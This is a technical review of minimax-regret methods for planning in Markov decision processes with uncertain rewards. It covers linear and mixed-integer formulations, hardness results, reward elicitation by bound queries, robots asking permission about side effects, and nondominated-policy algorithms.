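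The planner can compute the mean-variance choice efficiently by minimising a convex quadratic function over the visitation frequencies. But the variance term penalises a policy for unusually small regrets as well as unusually large ones. If the user gives the variance enough weight, a policy with a regret of 5 under both reward functions ranks above one with regrets of 0 and 1, a ranking that nobody concerned about regret should want.

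### Why planning stage by stage fails

Maximin planners work backwards one step at a time. Regan and Boutilier explain that doing the same for minimax regret gives the adversary too much power, because it can then set the rewards separately at each stage.

Suppose an agent acts twice, without discounting. Action x gives a reward of 1 under r1 and 0 under r2, and action y gives a reward of 0 under r1 and 1 under r2. Under either reward function, the best plan earns a total reward of 2.

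| Plan | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 | Maximum regret, same reward function throughout | Maximum regret, reward function may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x then x | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x then y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| y then x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| y then y | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If one reward function holds throughout, playing x then y is a good hedge, because exactly one of the two actions is rewarded. If the adversary can switch reward functions between steps, it can choose r2 for the first step and r1 for the second, and the plan gets no reward. The adversary can do the same to every unmixed plan, so all four have a maximum regret of 2 and the criterion ranks them equally.

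For a single reward function, regret can be divided into steps, as Rigter and colleagues show with an equation like the one for ordinary value. Each action has a gap, which is the value lost by taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards, instead of acting optimally from now on. A policy's regret is the expected sum of its gaps. For x then y, the gaps are 0 and 1 under r1, and 1 and 0 under r2, so the regret is 1 under either reward function. The error comes from taking the maximum over the reward functions at each step before adding, which combines the 1 from r2 with the 1 from r1.

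Randomising does not fix the method in general. If the rewards change so that action x earns 3 in the first step and 1 in the second under r1, while action y earns 1 and then 3 under r2, playing x then y earns 3 out of a possible 4 under either reward function. Its maximum regret is therefore 1. A planner that guards against a switch between reward functions, which can't happen, will choose x with probability 3/4 in the first step and 1/4 in the second. This limits the expected loss to 3/4 in each step, but the planner's maximum regret is 1.5 even without a switch.

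The step-by-step adversary is appropriate when the unknowns are independent. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) proves that the method is exact in that case, and also considers an adversary that can change the parameters only every n steps. A user's goals, however, normally stay the same from one step to the next, so Regan and Boutilier optimise over whole policies and require the adversary to commit to one reward function.

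### One linear program for a short list of rewards

Suppose the feasible reward set is a short list of reward functions r₁ to rₘ. The planner begins by solving m ordinary MDPs, which gives the best attainable value vᵢ under each rᵢ. It then looks for the visitation frequencies f and the number δ that solve this problem:

minimise δ

subject to

- vᵢ − rᵢ·f ≤ δ for every i from 1 to m
- Σₐ f(t, a) = α(t) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(t | s, a) f(s, a) for every state t
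- f(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a

The constraints in the first line make δ at least as large as every regret, so the smallest possible δ is the minimax regret. The other constraints ensure that some policy has the frequencies f. Every expression is linear in f and δ, so this is a linear program, which computers routinely solve even with many thousands of variables.

For Careful and Short, c and s are the frequencies of the long and short routes, with c + s = 1. The constraint for r1, 10 − 2c − 10s ≤ δ, simplifies to 8c ≤ δ, and the constraint for r2, 2 − 2c − s ≤ δ, simplifies to s ≤ δ. The smallest δ that satisfies both is 8/9, with s = 8/9, which matches the calculation with mixtures of the two policies.

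The method depends on known transitions and on randomised policies. Extending the two-step example to n steps shows why randomisation matters. At step t, action x gives a reward of wₜ under r1 only, and action y gives wₜ under r2 only. The best plan under either reward function earns W, the sum of all the wₜ. A deterministic plan's regret under r1 is the sum of the wₜ for the steps where it plays y, and its regret under r2 is the sum for the steps where it plays x. Its maximum regret is W/2 if and only if it splits the numbers into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. A randomised policy that chooses x or y with equal probability at every step has an expected regret of W/2 whatever the numbers are.

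Known transitions matter because they give a policy the same visitation frequencies in every candidate MDP. If the transitions differ, the policy has separate frequencies in each MDP, and the requirement that they all come from one policy is not linear. Lutz and colleagues prove that finding a minimax regret policy for a finite list of MDPs is NP-hard. Their proof takes a logical formula made up of clauses and builds one MDP for each clause. The states correspond to the formula's variables and the two actions to true and false, so a deterministic policy assigns a truth value to every variable. The policy has zero regret in an MDP exactly when its assignment satisfies the corresponding clause. The minimax regret is therefore zero if and only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, which is NP-hard to decide.

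### Rewards in a polytope

A polytope contains infinitely many reward functions, but a fixed policy's regret is always largest at one of the corners, or vertices. Every other point is a weighted average of the vertices. Because regret is a maximum of linear functions, the regret at any such point is at most the same weighted average of the regrets at the vertices.

If the polytope has few vertices, the planner can list them and solve the linear program above, as Xu shows. But a polytope defined by few inequalities can have very many vertices. For example, setting an upper and a lower bound on the reward of each of 50 state-action pairs takes only 100 inequalities, and the resulting box has 2⁵⁰ vertices, about 10¹⁵.

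Maximin over the same polytope can be solved as one linear program, even when the polytope has many vertices. For a given f, finding the reward function that minimises r·f is a linear problem, and duality allows it to be combined with the choice of f. Minimax regret also involves a rival policy g, and the adversary chooses r and g together to maximise r·g − r·f. Because r and g are both unknown, their product makes the problem non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a reward function and rival policy that no small change improves but whose regret is far below the maximum.

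Xu's hardness theorem applies to this maximisation. Given a fixed policy and a feasible reward set defined by a finite list of linear inequalities, deciding whether the policy's maximum regret is at least 1 is NP-complete, with problem size measured by the numbers of states, actions and inequalities. The problem is therefore NP-hard, but anyone given a suitable reward function and rival policy can quickly check that the regret is that large.

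The proof encodes a problem about whole numbers in the rewards. This can be the partition problem, which asks whether whole numbers w₁, …, wₙ with total W can be split into two groups with equal sums. Suppose an agent can either stop and receive 0 or continue to one of n states, each with equal probability. In state i, one action gives a reward of xᵢ and the other gives 1 − xᵢ. The feasible rewards are those in which every xᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and the sum of the wᵢxᵢ is W/2. An agent that knew the rewards would receive the larger of xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ in state i, which equals 1 only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. So the policy of stopping has a maximum regret of 1 if and only if every xᵢ can be 0 or 1 at once, which means that the numbers wᵢ can be split into two groups with equal sums.

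The theorem is about evaluating a given policy, whereas Xu and Mannor state in their abstract that computing the minimax regret strategy is NP-hard. Later work, including Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, repeats the claim in similar terms. The two tasks differ because someone might in principle find the right policy without being able to calculate its maximum regret. In the example just given, the rewards are symmetric between the two actions in each state, so tossing a fair coin in every state is a minimax regret policy. It earns 1/2 under every feasible reward function, and its maximum regret is 1/2 if and only if the numbers can be split. The policy is therefore easy to find, but δ is hard to compute, and a user who wants the guarantee needs δ.

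Later results show that finding the policy is also hard, though for wider kinds of uncertainty. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising the maximum regret is NP-hard even when the uncertain transition probabilities of different state-action pairs are independent.

Xu's proof also relies on inequalities that link the rewards of different state-action pairs, so it doesn't apply when the user gives only a separate interval for each reward, as in Regan and Boutilier's experiments. The theorem also doesn't rule out fast solutions for particular problems. Besides the case of few vertices, Xu identifies a second favourable case, in which few policies are nondominated, meaning optimal for at least one feasible reward function. Some minimax regret policy is always a random choice among the nondominated policies, and given a complete list of them,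 one linear program finds the probabilities. The difficulty is getting the list, which may be very long.

### Regan and Boutilier's algorithm

Regan and Boutilier's algorithm avoids listing the vertices by alternating between two calculations and adding reward functions only as needed. Operations researchers call this approach constraint generation, or Benders' decomposition.

The master problem is the linear program for a short list, with only the pairs of adversarial rewards and rival policies found so far on the list. Its solution is a policy f and a number δ′. Because the adversary can choose only from this list, δ′ can't be more than the true minimax regret.

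The subproblem removes that restriction and computes the maximum regret of f over the whole feasible reward set. This is at least the minimax regret, which is the smallest maximum regret any policy can achieve. If the maximum regret of f equals δ′, f is a minimax regret policy and the algorithm stops. Otherwise the algorithm adds to the list the adversarial reward and rival policy it just found, and solves the master problem again.

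Suppose the long route is worth 2 and the short route is worth anything from 1 to 10, and the list initially contains only r1, under which the short route is worth 10. The master problem selects Short with δ′ = 0. In the subproblem, the maximum regret of Short is 1, which occurs when the short route is worth 1, so the algorithm adds that reward function to the list as r2. The master problem now gives Short a probability of 8/9, with δ′ = 8/9. The maximum regret of this mixture over the whole interval is also 8/9, so the algorithm stops, having needed only two of the infinitely many reward functions.

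The user can also stop early, because the minimax regret always lies between δ′ and the maximum regret of the current policy. After the first round of the example, the user knows that Short has a maximum regret of 1 and that the minimax regret is between 0 and 1.

The subproblem is where the NP-hard calculation occurs. To avoid multiplying the unknown rewards by the unknown frequencies of the rival policy, Regan and Boutilier describe the rival by its values instead. V(s) is the value of starting in state s and acting optimally, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. For a fixed f, the planner solves this problem:

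maximise α·V − r·f

subject to

- r is in 𝓡
- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₜ P(t | s, a) V(t)
- V(s) ≥ Q(s, a)
- V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(s, a)(1 − I(s, a))
- Σₐ I(s, a) = 1, and every I(s, a) is 0 or 1

The variables I(s, a) record which action the rival takes in each state. Where I(s, a) is 1, the last term of the fourth line vanishes and V(s) must equal Q(s, a). Where it is 0, the term is a number M(s, a) large enough for the constraint to have no effect. Without these variables, the planner could make V, and with it the apparent regret, arbitrarily large. The problem is now linear except that each I(s, a) must be 0 or 1, which makes it a mixed-integer program. Solvers search through combinations of these 0-or-1 values, which can take exponentially long.

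Xu uses nearly the same program and mentions that others had independently proposed a similar one. One difference is that Xu uses a single M, the largest possible reward times the total discount, which is 200 if rewards reach 10 and γ is 0.95. Regan and Boutilier calculate a smaller M for each pair by comparing the best possible value when every reward is at its highest with the action's value when every reward is at its lowest.

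Xu also improves the policy differently. Each round takes the adversarial reward from the subproblem and shifts the visitation frequencies towards state-action pairs with high rewards under it, then moves to the nearest frequencies that a policy can produce. The shifts get smaller from round to round. This works in principle because maximum regret is a convex function of the frequencies, so every local minimum is global. But each round still requires solving a mixed-integer program, and the procedure has no lower limit like δ′ that the planner could use to decide when to stop. Xu reports no experiments with it.

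### The linear relaxation

The master problem is quick to solve, but the subproblem has one integer variable for every state-action pair. Regan and Boutilier therefore also tried letting each I(s, a) take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the subproblem an ordinary linear program, but its values V are no longer reliable because they can include a fraction of M.

The effect appears in the example when the planner evaluates Short. M is 8 for the long route and 9 for the short one. The true maximum regret is 1, which occurs when the short route is worth 1 and the rival earns 2. In the relaxed problem, the rival can split its choice between the two routes and appear to earn about 5.8, so the apparent regret is about 4.8. The relaxation still finds the right adversarial reward, with the short route worth 1.

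Regan and Boutilier therefore keep the reward function and discard the values. They solve an ordinary MDP under that reward function to find what the best rival policy actually earns, which is 2 in the example, so the correct regret is 1. In general, this gives the policy's true regret under some feasible reward function, though perhaps not the worst one, so it is a lower bound on the maximum regret.

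With the relaxed subproblem, the master problem's δ′ is still a valid lower bound on the minimax regret, because every pair on the list is a real possibility. But if the subproblem misses the worst reward function, the algorithm may stop too soon or fail to converge. If the subproblem had missed r2 in the example, the algorithm would have stopped at Short and reported a regret of 0 instead of 1. A lower bound can't guarantee that no policy does better than the chosen one by more than δ. The relaxed problem's value, 4.8 in the example, is an upper bound because loosening constraints can't lower a maximum, but it may be too high to be useful. A user who needs the guarantee can instead solve the exact subproblem once, on the final policy.

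Regan and Boutilier accepted the weaker result because they mainly wanted to use regret to choose which questions to ask. They also tried a method that needs only linear programs, alternating between finding the best rival for a fixed reward function and the worst reward function for a fixed rival. The relaxation was simpler and worked just as well.

### Timings and errors

Regan and Boutilier tested the algorithm on random MDPs with 5 actions and varying numbers of states. Each action could lead to only a few states, the discount factor was 0.95, and every state-action pair had its own randomly drawn interval of possible rewards. They used CPLEX, a commercial solver, on a server with two quad-core processors.

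For 20 MDPs with 10 states, they plotted the gap between the subproblem's and master problem's answers over roughly eight seconds. The gap shrank very quickly at first, and the algorithm needed relatively few reward functions, so a user could often stop early and lose little. But the time needed for an exact answer grew faster than linearly with the number of states, and they concluded that the exact method was feasible only for small MDPs. Maximin took much less time on such problems.

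The relaxation was far faster. Across 100 runs, its average relative error was well under 10% for both the minimax regret and the maximum regret of a given policy, and the error didn't grow with the size of the MDP. On the server problem, each minimax regret computation with the relaxation took under three seconds.

These errors are encouraging, but they could be measured only for MDPs small enough to solve exactly. Regan and Boutilier report no error figure for the server problem, where the relaxation was most useful. The average error is also a poor guide to the worst runs, and because the relaxation gives a lower bound, every error makes the policy look safer than it is. A user who only wants a sensible policy could reasonably accept this, but three seconds of computing on the larger problem did not yet provide the guarantee that leads others to choose minimax regret.

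## Asking the user about rewards, 2009–2020

Regan and Boutilier accepted an approximate regret calculation because they meant to repeat it each time the user answered a question. The system computes a minimax regret policy for the reward functions that are still feasible, asks the user a question, discards those that the answer rules out, and computes the policy again.

### What to ask and when to stop

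Correct answers can only shrink the feasible reward set, which cannot raise any policy's maximum regret. The minimax regret therefore never rises as the user answers questions. When it reaches zero, the system can stop asking, even if most of the rewards are still uncertain. The user can also stop earlier, once the possible loss seems too small to justify another question.

The calculation also helps identify useful questions. Besides the policy f, it produces the adversarial reward r and the rival policy g, and the maximum regret of f is r·g − r·f. If an answer leaves r in the feasible set, the maximum regret of f does not change. A good question is therefore likely to be about a reward that f or g collects.

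Wang and Boutilier had already used minimax regret to choose questions about single decisions. Their questions were standard gambles, in which the user compares a guaranteed outcome with a gamble between the best and worst possible outcomes.

For MDPs, Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, which ask whether the reward r(s, a) is at least some number b. A yes raises the lower bound on that reward to b, and a no reduces the upper bound to b. Since few people can judge a reward as a number, the system can rephrase the question as a standard gamble. If the best outcome counts as 1 and the worst as 0, asking whether an outcome's reward is at least 0.6 is the same as asking whether the user would take that outcome for certain over a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst.

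### Two rules for choosing the question

Let Δ(s, a) be the gap between the highest and lowest feasible rewards for a state-action pair. One rule asks about the pair with the largest gap and sets b at the midpoint, so that either answer halves the interval. The current-solution rule also uses the midpoint, but chooses the pair for which this number is largest:

max{f(s, a)Δ(s, a), g(s, a)Δ(s, a)}

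Here f(s, a) and g(s, a) are the visitation frequencies of the minimax regret policy and the adversary's policy. A wide interval matters little if neither policy visits the pair often.

Suppose the long route is worth exactly 2 and the short route is worth between 1 and 10. The user is also unsure about the reward for stopping at a charging station, which is between −20 and 20. On either route, the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having to stop there. The halving rule asks about the charging station first because its interval is the longest, at 40. It takes three questions to reduce that length to 5, and only then does the rule ask about the short route. The three answers are useless, because the charging station adds the same amount to the value of both policies and so cancels out of their regrets.

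Under the current-solution rule, the charging station has a weight of only 0.001 × 40 = 0.04. The minimax regret policy takes the short route with probability 8/9, which gives that route a weight of at least 8, so the system asks about it first. If the user says that the short route is worth at least 5.5, Short is certainly optimal and the interview is over. If the short route is really worth 1, the interview takes longer:

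| Question about the short route | Answer | Remaining interval | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 10 | 0.89 |
| Is it worth at least 5.5? | No | 1 to 5.5 | 0.78 |
| Is it worth at least 3.25? | No | 1 to 3.25 | 0.56 |
| Is it worth at least 2.125? | No | 1 to 2.125 | 0.11 |
| Is it worth at least 1.5625? | No | 1 to 1.5625 | 0 |

A user who could tolerate an expected loss of 0.2 would stop after the third answer.

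Asking whether the short route is worth at least 2 would have settled the choice at once, since Short is optimal if the answer is yes and Careful if it is no. Neither rule selects this question because both always use the midpoint. In slides for a later research proposal, Regan suggests scoring each question by how much it is guaranteed to reduce minimax regret, whatever the answer. This score is 0.89 for the question about 2 and 0.11 for the question about 5.5, but the system has to compute minimax regret twice for every question it considers. The score also looks only one question ahead, and *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that some answers are valuable only in combination with later ones.

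The current-solution rule can also choose the wrong pair. If every route passed through the charging station, its weight would be 40, and the system would ask the same three useless questions. The regret of f against g depends on the difference between their frequencies, so a reward that both policies collect equally often can't affect it. Weighting each interval by that difference would avoid this mistake.

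### The experiments of 2009

Regan and Boutilier tested both rules in simulated interviews. In each one, a program answered every question correctly, using a true reward function hidden from the planner.

On 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, the current-solution rule reduced maximum regret to zero in under 100 questions on average, or fewer than two for each of the 50 state-action pairs. Regan says in the slides that the halving rule needed twice as many. For comparison, narrowing all 50 intervals to 1% of their original length would take seven questions each, or 350 in total.

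When maximum regret reached zero, 67.8% of the original reward uncertainty remained under the current-solution rule, compared with 15.6% under the halving rule. These percentages must measure something like the combined length of the intervals, because each midpoint question halves the volume of the feasible set, and almost none of that volume would be left after 90 questions. The current-solution rule was more efficient because it left out rewards that didn't affect the choice of policy. This also makes its answers less useful for other problems. If the transition probabilities changed, a different policy might be best, and the choice could depend on rewards the user was never asked about.

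About 200 questions were enough for the server problem, and they concerned only 12% of its 900 state-action pairs. Each question takes under three seconds to compute, so the whole interview needs less than ten minutes of computing time. However, the fast calculation can understate maximum regret, so a result of zero doesn't prove that the policy is optimal.

In the server problem, the "user" is another computer program. Walsh and other researchers at IBM had studied data centres in which each part of the system reports how useful a given amount of computing resource would be to it. Working out this usefulness for every possible amount in advance could take too much computation, so a method that needs only a few values saves a lot of work. But a program doesn't get tired or struggle to understand the question, so this result is only weak evidence about interviews with people.

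### Additive rewards

Even 200 questions would be a long interview for a person. One way to shorten it is to assume that the reward is a sum of terms, each depending on one feature of the state. Boutilier's *CSC2534 Lecture3* illustrates this with cars that differ in colour, body style and power. Each feature has a scale from 0 to 1 and a weight. A red two-door car with 280 horsepower scores 1.0 for colour, 1.0 for body style and 0.7 for power. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, its utility is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85.

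The example has 36 possible cars. Without the assumption, the user would have to give 34 numbers, because the best car is fixed at 1 and the worst at 0. With the assumption, the user needs to give only six: four for the intermediate points on the three scales and two for the weights. The third weight follows from the other two because the weights sum to 1.

The assumption holds only if the user doesn't care how the features are combined. Consider two gambles on otherwise identical cars. The first gives an even chance of a powerful red car or a weak grey one, and the second gives an even chance of a weak red car or a powerful grey one. A user who doesn't care about combinations would be indifferent between them, because both give the same chances of each colour and each level of power. A user who likes red only on a powerful car would prefer the first gamble, and no additive function could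 represent their preferences.

Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, relaxes the assumption by letting each term depend on a small group of features, such as colour and power together. Most questions concern only one group, so the user doesn't have to imagine a complete outcome. A few must concern complete outcomes, to establish how much one group matters compared with another. Earlier work on regret-based questioning had not addressed this calibration problem.

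Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, developed ways of questioning users about additive rewards in MDPs, along with exact and approximate algorithms for finding robust policies. Additive rewards make a policy's value simpler to calculate, because it depends only on how often each feature takes each of its values, and not on how often combinations of those values occur.

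They evaluated these methods in two domains, assistive technology and computing systems that manage themselves. The assistive domain is based on COACH, a system that uses spoken or visual cues to guide a person through a small task such as washing their hands. In the slides, Regan describes good results on a simplified version of COACH. An expert on the task answers the questions, and practitioners had found it difficult to write the reward function by hand, so COACH is a better test than the server problem of whether people need such an interview.

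The same slides suggest adding a bonus for particular combinations of features to an otherwise additive reward. The user might not be able to say exactly which combinations earn the bonus, so the adversary would choose among the possible definitions as well as the possible rewards.

### Asking permission for side effects

Users also forget to mention things that matter to them. Someone who tells a robot to turn off a switch may not think to say whether it is allowed to cross the carpet on the way. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh used minimax regret to decide which of such side effects a robot should ask about.

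The robot knows the transition probabilities and the reward for its task, and describes each state by features such as its own location, the position of a box and whether the carpet is clean. It may change free features but not locked ones, and it treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. It finds the best policy under these restrictions by solving a linear program whose variables are the visitation frequencies, which must be zero for every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

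Before asking anything, the robot works out which unknown features could affect its plans. In the office example, it starts by assuming it may change all of them, and finds that the quickest path crosses the carpet. It then treats the carpet as locked, and its best plan is to move box 1 and open door 2. If box 1 is locked as well, it moves box 2 and opens door 2. If the carpet and both boxes are locked, it opens door 2 and goes around the boxes. No combination of permissions would make the robot move box 3 or open door 3, so it never needs to ask about them.

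Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure finds all the relevant features. In the worst case, the number of linear programs doubles with each additional relevant feature, but the robot can skip a combination if an earlier solution already respects it. In the office example, the robot skips 11 of the 16 combinations.

The robot may then ask one question about k features, and the user says for each whether it is free or locked. Let q be the set of features in the question and C the set that the user would in fact permit. After the answer, the robot can change only the features in both sets, besides those it already knew to be free. If u(q, C) is the value of the best policy it can then follow, the maximum regret of the question is

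MR(q) = max over q′ and C of (u(q′, C) − u(q, C))

where q′ is any other question about k features. This is the regret of a question, not of a policy. It compares the question with the best alternative question, so a policy that needs more than k permissions doesn't count against it.

An example adapted from slides by Zhang and colleagues shows why asking about the features on the best path can be a mistake. A robot's journey has two stages. In the first, it can cross carpet 1 at no cost, cross carpet 3 at a cost of 10, or avoid both at a cost of 20. In the second, it can cross carpet 2 at no cost or avoid it at a cost of 1. The robot may ask the user about two carpets.

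| Question | A worst case | Value after this question | Value after the best question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpets 1 and 2 | Only carpet 3 is free | −21 | −11 | 10 |
| Carpets 1 and 3 | Carpets 1 and 2 are free | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carpets 2 and 3 | Only carpet 1 is free | −21 | −1 | 20 |

If the robot were allowed to cross every carpet, it would cross carpets 1 and 2, but it should ask about carpets 1 and 3. Crossing carpet 2 can save only 1, while crossing carpet 3 saves 10 if the user refuses permission for carpet 1.

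The algorithm, MMRQ-k, finds the question with the smallest maximum regret without evaluating every set of k features. For each question it evaluates, it finds an adversarial policy, which is the policy that another question would have allowed and that beats the robot's by the most. In the example, an adversarial policy for the question about carpets 1 and 2 crosses only carpet 3. Every question that leaves out carpet 3 must have a maximum regret of at least 10, so the robot can skip those questions. The algorithm also chooses questions from a limited list of features. It adds any feature that an adversarial policy changes, and stops when the list contains all such features. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best question from the final list is the best overall. In one of their layouts, where the robot can ask about two of n carpets, the list never needs more than three carpets, but in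 another the algorithm has to evaluate every pair.

They compared it with a faster heuristic, Chain of Adversaries, which Viappiani and Boutilier developed in 2009 for recommender systems. The heuristic builds a question from the features the adversary would most like to change, without reconsidering earlier choices. In the three-carpet example, it asks about carpets 1 and 2.

The test was a navigation task on a 6 × 6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets, repeated 1,500 times. Carpet cells had zero cost, other cells had random costs, and a path without carpets was always available. Zhang and colleagues scaled the results so that the minimax regret question scored 0 and a useless question scored 1. In the earlier example, asking about carpets 1 and 2 scores 0.45, because its maximum regret is 10, compared with 1 for the minimax regret question and 21 for a useless one.

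MMRQ-k found a minimax regret question every time. The heuristic often did equally well when the robot could ask about only a few features, but fell behind as the number grew. The gap was widest at 4 of 10 relevant features. When the robot could ask about almost all the relevant features, even random questions were good. Zhang and colleagues also measured average regret for a user who permits each feature with probability p. Although MMRQ-k chooses questions to minimize worst-case regret, its average regret on this task was also lower than the heuristic's, except when p was close to 0 or 1.

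A poor question may leave the robot with a slow path, but it doesn't put the user at risk, because the robot still won't change anything without permission. Approximations are therefore much less dangerous here than in the 2009 method, where an error in the regret calculation could make the system stop too early with a bad policy.

The protection covers only features that the robot represents. If it has no feature for the cat, it will never ask whether it may frighten the cat. The method also assumes that the user's answer about one feature gives no information about the others, so the robot may ask about each of ten similar boxes when one answer would cover them all. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping such features.

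Permissions can also be conditional. A user might let the robot open a door if it closes the door afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for this, the heuristic used both parts of a two-part question on the door, covering whether the robot could open it and whether it could leave it open. MMRQ-k selected a question about the door and the carpet, because closing the door takes only one extra step.

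### Finding a safe policy to begin with

The 2018 algorithm improves on an existing safe policy. If every path to the switch crosses something the robot has no permission to change, the robot must first find a safe policy or show that none exists. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, address this problem without using minimax regret. They assume the robot knows the probability that each feature is free, and try to minimise the expected number of questions. Once the robot has a safe policy, it can use the 2018 algorithm to look for a better one.

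In their example, one path changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and each of the others with probability 0.6. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because half the time it is locked, which rules out both paths at once. Starting with one of the other features, which are more likely to be free, takes 2.24.

The robot therefore keeps two lists. The first contains the features on each path, and no safe policy exists once every path includes a locked feature. The second contains the smallest sets of features that would block every path if locked, which here are {1} and {2, 3}. A safe policy exists once each of these sets includes a free feature. The robot scores each possible question by estimating how much progress the answer would make on the two lists. Feature 1 has a 50% chance of being free, which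 would put a free feature in one of the two blocking sets, and a 50% chance of being locked, which would block both paths. Its score is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for either of the other features.

This score can rank features poorly when one outcome is far more likely than the other. If feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, feature 1 still ranks first, and the robot needs 2.71 questions on average. Another score, which takes more computation, also includes an estimate of how likely a safe policy is to exist. Using it, the robot starts with feature 2 and needs 2.09 questions on average.

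Zhang and colleagues tested both scores on 6 × 6 grids with walls and up to 14 carpets, running 200 trials for each setting. With either score, the robot asked close to the smallest possible number of questions on average, and the score that takes more computation did slightly better. Finding the optimal question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, so larger problems require some approximation. The experiments also assume that the robot knows its probabilities exactly, but in practice it would need a source for them.

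### Wrong answers and hard questions

No people answered questions in the 2009 experiments or on the carpet grids, so the results don't show what happens when users make mistakes. If the feasible set consists of separate intervals, the system can't detect a mistake. Each new question concerns a number inside the remaining interval, so either answer is consistent with the earlier ones. Suppose the short route is worth 10, but the user mistakenly says it isn't worth at least 2. The system then follows Careful and reports a maximum regret of 0, although the real regret is 8.

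A long interview is likely to contain such a mistake. If users get 1% of answers wrong, the chance that all 100 answers are correct is about 37%, and if they get 5% wrong, it is below 1%. Many mistakes would be harmless because they lead to the same policy, but the calculation doesn't show which ones.

When a robot asks a user for permission, a mistaken yes can lead to the damage that the user wanted to prevent, while a mistaken no only wastes time. The robot could reduce the risk of damage by asking again about only the few features that its final policy would change.

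Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work but did consider users who answer "I'm not sure". In the slides, Regan proposes treating this answer as evidence that the reward is close to b, between b − ε and b + ε for a small ε. This makes sense if the user has thought about the question and finds the two options about equally good. But if the user has no idea, this approach still narrows the range of possible rewards more than a yes or a no would, and may exclude the true reward.

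A more cautious approach would leave a margin around every answer. If the user says the short route is worth at least 2, the system could conclude only that it is worth at least 1.5. Small errors of judgement would then do no harm, but the minimax regret would fall to 0.47 instead of 0, and asking the same question again wouldn't reduce it. Other researchers have modelled errors with probabilities, sometimes assuming noisier answers about situations the user has not experienced recently. The system can then recover from a mistake, but it no longer has a guaranteed bound on regret.

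With standard gambles, the problem is that people's answers may be systematically wrong as a measure of utility. The method assumes that users maximise expected utility, but the Allais choices and the common ratio effect show that many don't. If a user's answers follow either pattern, no reward function fits them all. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, finds that the standard process can be incompatible with cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory. It develops a new process.

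Bound queries also concern immediate reward, which people easily confuse with long-term value. The participant who rewarded the agent for standing at the water would presumably have said yes if asked whether that reward was at least 0. Replacing the number with a gamble wouldn't help unless the question also made clear that the reward recurs at every step.

Asking users to compare whole courses of action avoids this confusion. Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, assume that the user can rank individual rewards but can't put numbers on them. Their algorithm computes a policy step by step and asks a tutor to compare two sequences of rewards only when it can't determine which is better. Each answer adds a linear inequality, so the feasible reward set remains a polytope. In 2017, Zhang, Durfee and Singh considered a robot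 that asks its operator to choose the best of k options, and showed that the robot loses nothing by offering only complete policies.

In the Careful and Short example, asking the user which route they prefer would settle the choice without any numbers. Two policies for the 90-state server problem are harder to compare, because they may differ in dozens of states and each can lead to many different sequences of events. Regan suggests in the slides that users may find it easier to compare single trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions. But one trajectory shows only part of what a policy does, so the user would probably have to compare many.

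## Faster algorithms and wider uncertainty, 2010–2026

The slowest part of the 2009 algorithm was the mixed-integer program that searched for an adversarial reward and a rival policy. Researchers have since found ways to avoid that search and have applied minimax regret to problems where the transition probabilities are also uncertain.

### A list of possible rivals

The adversary's best rival policy is always optimal for the reward function it picks, so the adversary only needs to consider nondominated policies, which are those optimal for at least one feasible reward function. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, used this fact to replace the mixed-integer program. For each policy g in a full list of nondominated policies, the planner finds the feasible reward function r that maximises r·g − r·f. Because g is fixed,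 this is a small linear program. The largest of these maximum values is the maximum regret of f, and the rest of the constraint generation works as before.

For example, suppose the long route is worth 2 and the short route is worth x, which is between 1 and 10. The policy Middle takes a third route, which shares part of the short one and is worth 1.2 + x/2.

| Value of x | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
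| 1 to 1.6 | Careful |
| 1.6 to 2.4 | Middle |
| 2.4 to 10 | Short |

All three policies are on the list. A fourth route worth 1.5 for every value of x would never be optimal, so the planner could leave it out.

Regan and Boutilier tested this on tiny random MDPs with 5 actions and 3 to 7 states. The planner still needed the list of policies, but solving many small programs took about a tenth as long as solving the mixed-integer program. Xu and Mannor's linear program, which handles the whole list at once, took more than 100 seconds when the list had over 1,000 policies.

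### Finding the nondominated policies

To build the list, Regan and Boutilier adapted Witness, an algorithm from research on agents that can't observe their state directly. Their version, πWitness, starts with the optimal policy for an arbitrary feasible reward function. It then considers changing each listed policy so that the agent takes a different first action in one state and follows the original policy afterwards. For each change, a linear program searches for a feasible reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If there is one, the algorithm solves the MDP for that reward function and adds the optimal policy to the list.

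In the example, suppose the list contains only Careful and Short. At x = 2 both are worth 2, but an agent that switched to the third route would get 2.2. The reward function at x = 2 is therefore a "witness" that the list is missing a policy, and solving the MDP with that reward function yields Middle.

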